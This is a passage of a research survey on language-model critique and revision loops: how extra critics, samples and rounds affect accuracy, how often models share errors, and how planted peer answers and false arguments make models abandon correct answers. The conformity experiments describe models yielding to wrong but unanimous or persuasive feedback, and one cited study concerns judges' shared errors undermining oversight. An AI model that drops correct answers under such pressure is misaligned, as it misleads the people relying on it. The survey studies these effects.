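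Evidence helped little when the first answers were already good. On history questions, about 89% of the claims had support at the start. *FactCorrector* raised that share by at most about 4%, while most of the rival methods lowered it. *FactCorrector* never lowered it, partly because it keeps a revision only if the revision scores higher on its own scoring method, which also produced the reported results.

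Results were less favorable when people checked 30 corrected answers. The revisions fixed 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. The answers averaged 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims, so revision fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 true claims per answer, although a lost claim may only have been left out. In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues started from 100 true claims and supplied evidence both for and against them. Depending on the model, 13% to 40% of the claims no longer meant the same after correction. A critic with documents can still cause a reviser to change a right answer if some of the documents are wrong.

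## What happens as critics and rounds are added

A designer can get more criticism by using different models as critics, sampling several critiques from the same critic, or running more rounds of revision. Researchers have measured the effects of repeated samples and extra rounds in some detail, but have hardly measured the effect of adding different critics.

### Adding different critics

By December 2026, apparently no one had published an experiment that added different weak critics one at a time and plotted the accuracy of the revised answers. *N-Critics* used at most two critics on factual questions. In *MAMM-Refine*, adding a third model raised faithfulness by only 0.7 points.

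N-Critics could not separate the effect of an extra critique from the effect of the added model's knowledge. An experimenter could do so by comparing five critiques from five models with five critiques from the best of those models. If the critiques from five models helped more, the variety of models would be the likely cause. Mistakes that all five models share would still limit how much either set of critiques could help.

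### Sampling the same critic repeatedly

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 36-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 456 competitive-programming problems. The same model then judged each solution between one and eight times, and the system submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts. Accuracy rose from about 0.43 with one verdict per solution to 0.48 with eight. A perfect judge would have reached 0.54, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

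The seven extra verdicts therefore closed a little under half of the gap. After training, the model used about 10,000 tokens for a verdict and about 60,000 for a solution, so judging a solution eight times probably took more tokens than writing it.

In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. They sampled many critiques of each proposal from one critic and counted the verdicts as votes. More samples made the vote better at ranking good proposals above bad ones, but the gains largely stopped at 16.

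The split of the vote also helped identify which verdicts to check. When at least four of the 16 critiques disagreed with the majority, the researchers could run the proposed change to see if it worked. This rule caught about 70% of the critic's mistakes and required testing about 30% of the proposals. For the remaining mistakes, at least 13 of the 16 critiques agreed on the wrong verdict, so more samples would hardly have helped.

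Bai and colleagues also used small critics to help a stronger generator. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 16 changes at a time, and the system tested only the one the critic picked. With the same number of real tests, the average final score was 38.8 without a critic, 39.2 with an untrained 9-billion-parameter critic, 39.9 with Gemini as its own critic and 41.5 with the 9-billion-parameter critic after training. That training used critiques written by Gemini and the measured results of thousands of earlier changes, so the trained critic was not weaker than Gemini at this task despite being smaller.

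In both experiments the critics selected or predicted, and no model revised anything in response, so the results don't show whether a reviser would benefit from reading 16 critiques instead of one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues' full system does include revision, but its reviser reads only one randomly chosen negative verdict.

### Adding rounds of revision

Later rounds helped most clearly on a task with many errors to fix. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had a language model score news summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the article. The same model then rewrote every summary that scored below 5, for up to five rounds. Faithfulness kept improving for up to four rounds, and only a handful of summaries needed a fifth.

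The number of rounds a summary needed was unrelated to how faithful it was at the start or how many errors it contained. If the later rounds were dealing with harder cases, these should have been related, so some of the extra rounds may reflect inconsistent scoring by the critic. The automatic measure of faithfulness was also imperfect. On a second set of summaries, it gave one model's edits higher scores than edits made by people. The critic could read the article, so the result provides little evidence about cases where facts must be recalled from memory.

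*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how often each round of revision fixed a wrong answer and how often it broke a correct one. Its generator, Qwen2.5-7B, initially solved 235 of 500 competition maths problems, then revised its solutions over three rounds with one of six critics. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems, written as fixed/broken.

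| Critic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 55 / 17 | 30 / 11 | 20 / 18 | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the generator itself) | 70 / 3 | 31 / 9 | 21 / 15 | 66.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78 / 6 | 29 / 4 | 22 / 15 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning at length | 169 / 4 | 30 / 7 | 12 / 11 | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 187 / 7 | 29 / 7 | 11 / 19 | 85.8% |
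| Qwen3-4B, trained as a critic | 208 / 3 | 12 / 6 | 9 / 6 | 89.8% |

Across the six critics, the number of problems fixed fell from 767 in the first round to 161 in the second and 95 in the third. The number broken rose from 40 to 44 to 84. By the third round, revision was breaking almost as many answers as it fixed, and with the DeepSeek critic it broke more than it fixed.

Llama 3.1-8B is probably the only one of these critics that is weaker at maths than the generator. With its critiques, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 80.6% to 84.1% in the first round, then fell to 82.8% in the second and stayed there. Accuracy on a set of Chinese exam questions peaked after two rounds, and on the 500 problems in the table it was still rising slightly after three. Accuracy peaked earliest on GSM8K, where the generator started out most accurate.

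In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tracked changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong as models criticised and corrected their own maths solutions. Answers changed most often in the early rounds. For some models and rounds, the corrections broke more individual solutions than they fixed. Final accuracy usually rose anyway, because the system took a majority vote over eight separately revised solutions, and the vote could still be right when a few of them had been broken.

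One geometry problem, whose answer is 28°, illustrates this. One solution gave 28° after the second and third rounds but 112° after the fourth. Another already had the right answer when the critic proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The reviser ignored the equation and kept 28°. Five of the eight solutions ended with the right answer, so the vote was correct.

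More rounds did not steadily improve the vote. On 40 problems, with eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so much of this variation could be chance.

### Why later rounds gain less

The first round fixes the easy errors and leaves the harder ones. Meanwhile, the number of correct answers that further revision could make wrong stays about the same or grows.

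In this invented example, a generator answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of its 200 errors, 100 are easy to fix and each have a 50% chance of being corrected in each round. The other 100 are hard to fix and each have a 5% chance. Each round also makes 2% of the right answers wrong, and for simplicity those are never corrected.

| Round | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
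| 1 | 55 | 16 | 83.9% |
| 2 | 30 | 17 | 85.2% |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 85.2% |
| 4 | 11 | 17 | 84.5% |

Revision starts to do harm in later rounds only because most of the easy errors are already gone. The critic and the reviser are no worse in round four than in round one.

In *AgentV-RL*, Qwen2.5-7B criticised itself over three rounds. Its beneficial revision rate fell from 26% to 16% to 12%, as the example would predict, but its harmful revision rate also rose, from 1.3% to 3.0% to 4.6%. One possible reason is that the model is easier to talk out of an answer it has only just got right, but the published figures don't show which answers went from right to wrong.

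On closed-book questions, the loop may run out of easy errors to fix even sooner. If neither the critic nor the generator can supply a fact, the error is hard to fix from the first round, and further rounds add no new information. On a maths problem, the model can use those rounds to try another method.

### When to stop

Most systems stop when the answer no longer changes, when the critics raise no more objections, or after a fixed number of rounds. These rules work differently when a critic objects to every answer, which is a realistic concern with weak critics.

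*Adaptive Replay Refinement*, a later paper by Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), uses a strict version of the first rule. The reviser sees only the question and its current solution, and always chooses the most probable next token. If it reproduces the solution exactly, further rounds cannot change it. The reviser did so in 49% of first revisions, though a solution it leaves unchanged can still be wrong.

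That guarantee no longer holds when outside critics write new comments in each round. If a critic always reports a problem but the reviser keeps its answer, the loop stops early, which is good when the answer is right. If the reviser changes its answer each time, the answer may alternate between two candidates indefinitely.

Stopping once the critics accept an answer protects right answers from further revision. But if a critic always objects, the loop never ends by itself, and requiring unanimity makes this more likely. Zhang, Guo and colleagues stop only when all eight verdicts are favourable. During training, their model learned to accept about 96% of correct solutions, so if its verdicts were independent, all eight would accept a correct solution 72% of the time. For eight independent critics that each wrongly reject 20% of correct solutions, the figure would be 17%, and most right answers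 would be revised unnecessarily.

A critic can also accept answers it should reject. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all its answers correct, so it never retried.

A fixed cap on rounds ends any loop, but the system then returns whichever answer is current in the last round. If a critic always objects, even right answers go through every round. If each round made 5% of the remaining right answers wrong, and none were later corrected, five rounds would make about 23% of the original right answers wrong.

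Researchers often combine the rules. Lee and colleagues stopped once a summary scored 5 or after five rounds. When they let the loop stop at a score of 4, the final summaries were less faithful, so the extra rounds helped on that task. A system can also keep the answers from every round and choose among them at the end, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues do. When two solutions have the same number of favourable verdicts, they choose the earlier one, because a mistaken verdict can lead the reviser to spoil a correct solution.

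Other systems use the model's confidence to decide when to stop, so they don't rely on an overcritical critic. *CoRefine* (2026) needed only 1.4 to 4.8 rounds on average, depending on the maximum allowed. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, a rival method that stopped sampling based on confidence saved about half the computation but scored 1.2 to 9.5 points lower.

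### Spending the same computation on more answers

Mirzaei compared three rounds of self-critique with choosing the most common of several sampled answers, a baseline that N-Critics lacked. Both methods generated the same number of tokens, and each test had 150 maths problems.

| Model and problem set | One answer | Three rounds of self-critique | Most common answer, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
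| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-critique used about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, yet accuracy stayed exactly the same in five of the six tests and fell in the other. Mirzaei also tested debate between three copies of the same model, using the two smaller model sizes. Debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below the baseline, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

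The gains in *Refining Over Resampling* look weaker because four rounds of refinement took 13 model calls per solution, while the majority-vote baseline took one. Critiques also contributed little to the largest gain. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions and 58.0% with refinement, but it scored 55.6% when it rewrote its solutions without any critique.

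*Adaptive Replay Refinement* compared refinement with majority voting at equal computation on five sets of competition problems. Refinement tied on three sets and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Revision used so much of the computation that refinement collected only about a sixth as many votes. Refinement finished sooner, however, because it needed 41% to 61% as many sequential steps.

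Revision did better in competitive programming. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, Zhang, Guo and colleagues' system solved 49% of the problems by revising one solution repeatedly, and 45% by writing separate solutions and picking one. Repeated revision levelled off at about 55%. The experiment favoured revision because programs can't easily be put to a majority vote, so extra solutions help only if the critic can pick the right one, and because the researchers had trained the model to judge and revise its own work.

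Short factual answers are as easy to tally as maths answers, so majority voting is the natural alternative there too. But in all of these comparisons the model criticised itself, and weaker critics are cheaper. If three critics each cost a tenth as much to run as the generator, then a first answer, three critiques and a revision together cost about as much as 2.3 answers from the generator, ignoring the cost of processing input.

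Voting gains little with the compute of about two answers, because two answers that disagree only produce a tie. In Mirzaei's GSM8K test with the 3-billion-parameter model, voting raised accuracy from 84.4% with one sampled answer to 85.4% with the compute of about 2.4 answers. One round with low-compute critics would therefore have had to add only about a point to match voting. Five rounds would use as much compute as 7.5 answers, and with that much compute voting gained about four points.

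## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

Extra critics add little if they make the same mistakes as one another, and nothing if they make the same mistakes as the model they critique. Few researchers have measured this overlap for written critiques, but several groups have measured it for models that answer questions or judge answers.

### Two measures of overlap

Researchers look only at models' errors. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

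One measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

The other measure is the correlation between lists of errors. Each model gets a list with a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. If the two models are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂, then

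correlation = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, and on about 17% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

Correlation ignores which wrong answer each model gives, but this affects whether a critic objects to an error. A critic that would give the same wrong answer as the generator will approve it, while one that would give a different wrong answer may still object. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

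### From correlation to effective votes

The formula already used for the effective number of votes comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Suppose the errors of k judges each have variance σ² and an average correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

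effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. For k judges with average correlation r, the number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 2.18 for these nine. Five judges with the same average correlation would give 1.95, and adding more judges could not raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested the ceiling with 32 models on the same three datasets. The models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges did.

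The number of effective votes describes how much an average of the judges' errors varies, and it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also counts errors caused by hard or ambiguous questions as shared error. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from those that human annotators had given, and these panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Some of the loss therefore comes from the questions, though the model panels lost much more than the simulated human panels did.

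### Nine judges against the best of them

Kohli's judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Each of these three datasets had 1,000 items. For each item, 100 people had chosen a label, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers.

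The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the judges kept their error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

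The panel of nine judges beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. All nine were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If they erred independently, the expected number would be less than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy, and tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

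Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456. Critics also write out their reasoning, so this is slightly discouraging.

Comparing a panel with its best judge is a demanding test, because nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key. Panels look better against their average member, which is the comparison Kohli says Verga and colleagues made. A panel with few effective votes can also beat every member, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes. But Kohli's comparison with the best judge is more relevant here, because a designer who adds weak critics to a strong generator has already chosen a model that the designer believes is the best.

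### Whether weak critics share fewer errors with a strong model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another answered multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% on the second (33% by chance). Two models shared wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, and also when both were accurate, even if their developers differed.

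A weak critic's errors overlap less with a strong generator's than another strong model's would, which is some reason to favour weak critics, but the overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. On the second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies about 74% agreement between two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy. The figure is about 58% if one of them is instead one standard deviation below average.

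These percentages also leave out questions that only one of the two models gets wrong, and a weak critic gets many questions wrong that a stronger model gets right. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key. A judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Each judge therefore understated the accuracy of models better than itself, so a weak critic working this way would reject many correct answers.

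*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of five small judges, with up to 9 billion parameters, and six strong ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on the same 400 RewardBench pairs. The average error correlation was 0.42 between strong judges from different developers, 0.20 between small judges, and 0.07 between a strong judge and a small one.

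| Panel | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small judges | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three strong judges from different developers | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six strong judges | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six strong and five small judges | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Adding the small judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes and raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or six pairs. This may overstate the small judges' help, because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors, and a panel of eleven rarely ties, while a panel of six can. A panel of three strong judges was more accurate than the mixed panel, despite having the fewest effective votes in the table. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the strong judges were barely more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

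The correlation of 0.07 is low partly because the judges have unequal error rates. If one judge is wrong 11% of the time and the other 34%, the correlation between their errors can reach only about 0.49, even if the weaker judge misses everything the stronger one misses.

The averages give a rough estimate of how such a judge would do as a critic. Over 1,000 pairs, a strong judge makes about 110 errors. A small judge would be right on about 62 of those pairs but wrong on about 292 of the 890 that the strong judge got right. If it objected whenever it disagreed, only 18% of its objections would be justified, below the 43% at which revision broke even in the earlier constructed example. Another strong judge would catch fewer errors, about 51, but would wrongly dispute only about 51 correct verdicts, so half of its objections would be justified.

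The small judge's 62 catches are also only seven more than the 55 expected from random guessing, since each pair has just two possible verdicts.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without reference answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the effect was larger for smaller judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. A small critic from the generator's own family may therefore be the most likely to miss its errors.

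### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The judges in Kohli's experiments were given the relevant sentences. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access or documents. Their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors were not spread randomly across the wrong options. The 87% is probably the share of wrong models that picked the most popular wrong option. A figure calculated that way would be higher than Kim and colleagues' figure for pairs of models, even on identical data.

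A majority vote of all fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to shared errors. Giving every model an equal vote must also have contributed, since the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. The vote still scored almost ten points above the average model and beat eleven of the fifteen, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

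At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model missed 29, but at least one other model answered 24 of those correctly. This is the study's most encouraging result for a critique loop, because the panel nearly always contained the correct answer. The difficulty is identifying which model is right, and voting did that badly.

Some of the shared errors are due more to the questions than to the models. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a resolution that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. The multiple-choice format may also inflate the overlap, since all the models that can't answer a question correctly can pick the same plausible wrong option.

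Open-ended questions allow many more false answers than multiple-choice questions do. *HalluScore* (2026) measured how often pairs of models hallucinated on the same factual questions and found overlaps of 66% to 70% between models of the same family. These figures include cases where the two models invented different answers, so one could still have objected to the other's. The raw overlap also rises with the number of errors, so it can't show whether weak models resemble each other more than strong ones do.

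### Choosing critics that differ

The evidence is mixed for the usual advice to choose critics from different developers. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found slightly less correlation within families than across them.

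Capability may matter more than developer to how often models make the same mistakes. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't really conflict with Kim and colleagues' findings, because on their second leaderboard the effect of a shared developer was also small compared with the effect of accuracy.

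Using different prompts or training seeds to make one model behave like several does not seem to help much. Hossain and colleagues gave each small model two different prompts, and on RewardBench, judges with the same prompt style had errors no more correlated than judges with different styles. Two copies of a model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the 0.24 average between different models in that panel.

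Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the classifier's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of this overlap may reflect a shared tendency to grade more harshly than the human raters.

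The best argument for including weaker models comes from Li and colleagues, who started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. On all four datasets, they found replacements that made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the gain, so part of it may be luck. Still, a mediocre judge can improve a panel more than another excellent judge that gives the same answers as the rest. To get this benefit, a designer would have to measure how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, because neither a model's developer nor its rank predicts this well enough.

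### What votes leave out

A reviser that reads nine critiques can use the one that is right even if the other eight are wrong, whereas a majority vote would overrule it. In the Milhouse example, a single critique that mentions Nixon might be enough. Critiques could therefore fix errors that a vote could not, such as the best model's wrong answers to the 24 questions that another model answered correctly.

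How often this happens depends on how well the reviser can judge the critics' reasons, which no voting study measures. When the answer is a recalled fact, the reviser can check those reasons only against its own memory. Shared errors may also do more harm in written critiques than in votes, because several critics that make the same error will each give an argument for it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) has the closest measurement for written criticism. One review from each of two models found 85 of 150 known errors together, while two reviews from the first model found 64. This agrees with the gain Wan and colleagues saw when GPT-4o and Claude looked for unsupported sentences together. The two models still tended to miss the same errors, since independent reviews with the same individual success rates would have found about 96.

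Some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from variety, because the second model's single review found 64 errors, as many as the first model's two reviews combined. The totals also count only real errors, whereas a reviser would also receive the reviewers' false objections.

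## Experiments that give a model wrong feedback

A model that revises its answer after reading several critiques will also read false objections. To measure how it responds to them, researchers write the feedback themselves or give the same feedback regardless of the model's answer. Most of these experiments show the model other answers to the question, with or without reasons, rather than critiques of its own answer. They are still the best evidence on how easily agreement among critics can make a model give up a correct answer.

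### Six peers who agree

The psychologist Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that people often abandon a correct judgement when a whole group contradicts them. Qu and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets on logic, science and popular misconceptions. Each model answered a question, read one line from each of six invented peers, such as "I would go with (C)", and answered again.

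In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers lost, split peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, split peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
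| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

The rate of harmful revisions (right answers changed to wrong ones) rose by 47 points when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, but the rate of beneficial revisions (wrong to right) rose by only 19 points when they all gave the right one. The models responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost any unanimous answer, right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored the peers, so it lost few right answers but fixed hardly any wrong ones. Mistral-7B was unstable, changing 44.3% of its answers even when all six peers wrote that they were unsure.

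Models that started with a wrong answer also tended to switch to the peers' wrong answer. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to it. In a loop with several rounds, these changes would remove disagreement that might have revealed an error.

Qu and colleagues also varied how many of the six peers answered rather than saying they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when no peer answered, 31.2% when two did, 31.5% when four did and 34.9% when all six did. Half of the peers who answered were right and half were wrong, so the increase came from more opinions, not from a larger majority. When the number of peers with a title such as "team leader" rose from one to five, the rate at which the models switched to those peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points, whether that answer was right or wrong. Labeling a weak critic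 an expert may therefore make its mistakes more harmful.

Tests that use multiple-choice questions probably understate how often wrong feedback makes a model abandon a fact it recalled correctly. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a test in which 23 open-weight models were told that several peers all agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers to multiple-choice questions but 71.0% of their right answers to open factual questions. A model can reconsider each option in a multiple-choice question, but on an open question it has only its memory to compare with the group's answer.

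### Whether misleading is really easier than correcting

Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the imbalance they found. The peers in their experiment gave no reasons, and feedback without reasons may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to help it solve a question it got wrong. The questions a model got wrong at first were also harder than the ones it got right.

The choice of baseline also exaggerates the imbalance. When peers were split, the right answer had three votes and no other answer had more than one, so a model that started out wrong was already getting help. The gap is smaller when the unanimous conditions are compared with each other: the model lost 62.9% of its right answers and fixed 51.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, unanimous peers who contradict the model raise its accuracy if they are right in at least 55% of the cases where either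 they or the model is right. Weak critics of a strong generator may well be right less often than that. In Hossain and colleagues' data, a small judge that disagreed with a strong one was right only about 18% of the time, though several small judges in agreement would do better.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, reached a more favourable result with five copies of GPT-4o. They studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 first answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after also reading their reasoning. The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so a study without that condition would overestimate how many changes the other copies caused.

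The researchers then looked only at answers that GPT-4o had kept after reconsidering them. They compared right answers with wrong answers to questions that at least one peer had answered correctly, and adjusted for how many peers shared the model's first answer. After seeing the peers' answers, the model corrected 33% of the wrong answers and abandoned 24% of the right ones. With reasoning included, the figures were 40% and 32%. GPT-4o was somewhat easier to correct than to mislead when at least one peer had the right answer.

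When a model kept a wrong answer after reconsidering, none of its four peers was right in 49% of cases, and a majority was right in only 11%. These peers were as strong as the model they influenced, so weak critics would probably be right even less often.

Hao and colleagues also tested how many right peers it takes to correct an error. For each of 250 wrong answers, they showed the model four planted peer answers without reasons. The model ended up with the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peer gave it, 14.0% when one did and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% when two did, and 89.2% when three did. These results give less reason to expect a reviser to pick out the one right comment among several wrong ones. Both right and wrong critics can give reasons for their answers, which these peers did not.

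### What reasons add

In the same study, 487 answers stayed the same when GPT-4o reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but changed to a peer's answer when it read their reasoning. Of these changes, 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and 36% from one wrong answer to another.

Reading the peers' reasoning mattered most when no peer shared the model's correct answer. The model then dropped that answer 95.9% of the time, compared with 68.4% when it saw only the peers' answers. When three of the four peers shared its correct answer, the model dropped it about 6% of the time in either case. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote of the five copies scored 77.35% whether they reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

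Hao and colleagues simulated a single peer that defended one wrong answer in four ways, to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of an answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the false arguments. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
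| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general remarks that solve nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

General remarks affected the three models differently, but a specific false argument was the most persuasive message for all of them. Rates in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already yielded to its peers. That choice may also explain why the other two models seem so much more resistant. The researchers also told the model that its earlier answer was right, which was true in only about half of cases. A weak critic might write less convincing arguments than GPT-5.4, although the long, mistaken objection to a valid proof in *DeepCritic* came from a 7B model.

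In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 models answer medical exam questions after reading responses from planted peers that gave a wrong answer. On one set of hard questions, the model adopted the wrong answer 85% of the time when two peers gave reasons tied to details of the patient's case, and 73% when one did. That single peer was about as persuasive as two peers with generic reasons. The model also adopted a wrong answer more often when it was stated confidently (42% of 100 cases) than when the same answer was hedged (14%).

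### A stronger model among weaker ones

In the experiments described above, the peers were invented or were copies of the same model. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in teams of three. In each of two rounds, every model read the others' answers and reasoning and then answered again. A majority vote decided the team's answer.

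Wynn and colleagues tested debate in five teams that combined GPT-4o-mini with weaker models, using three sets of questions. On the exam questions of MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. A team of GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models scored 65.8% before the debate and 58.8% after it. A team of GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models rose from 65.0% to 68.0%. Across the three sets, only one of the teams' 15 final scores was higher than GPT-4o-mini's own, and it came from a team with two copies of GPT-4o-mini on school maths.

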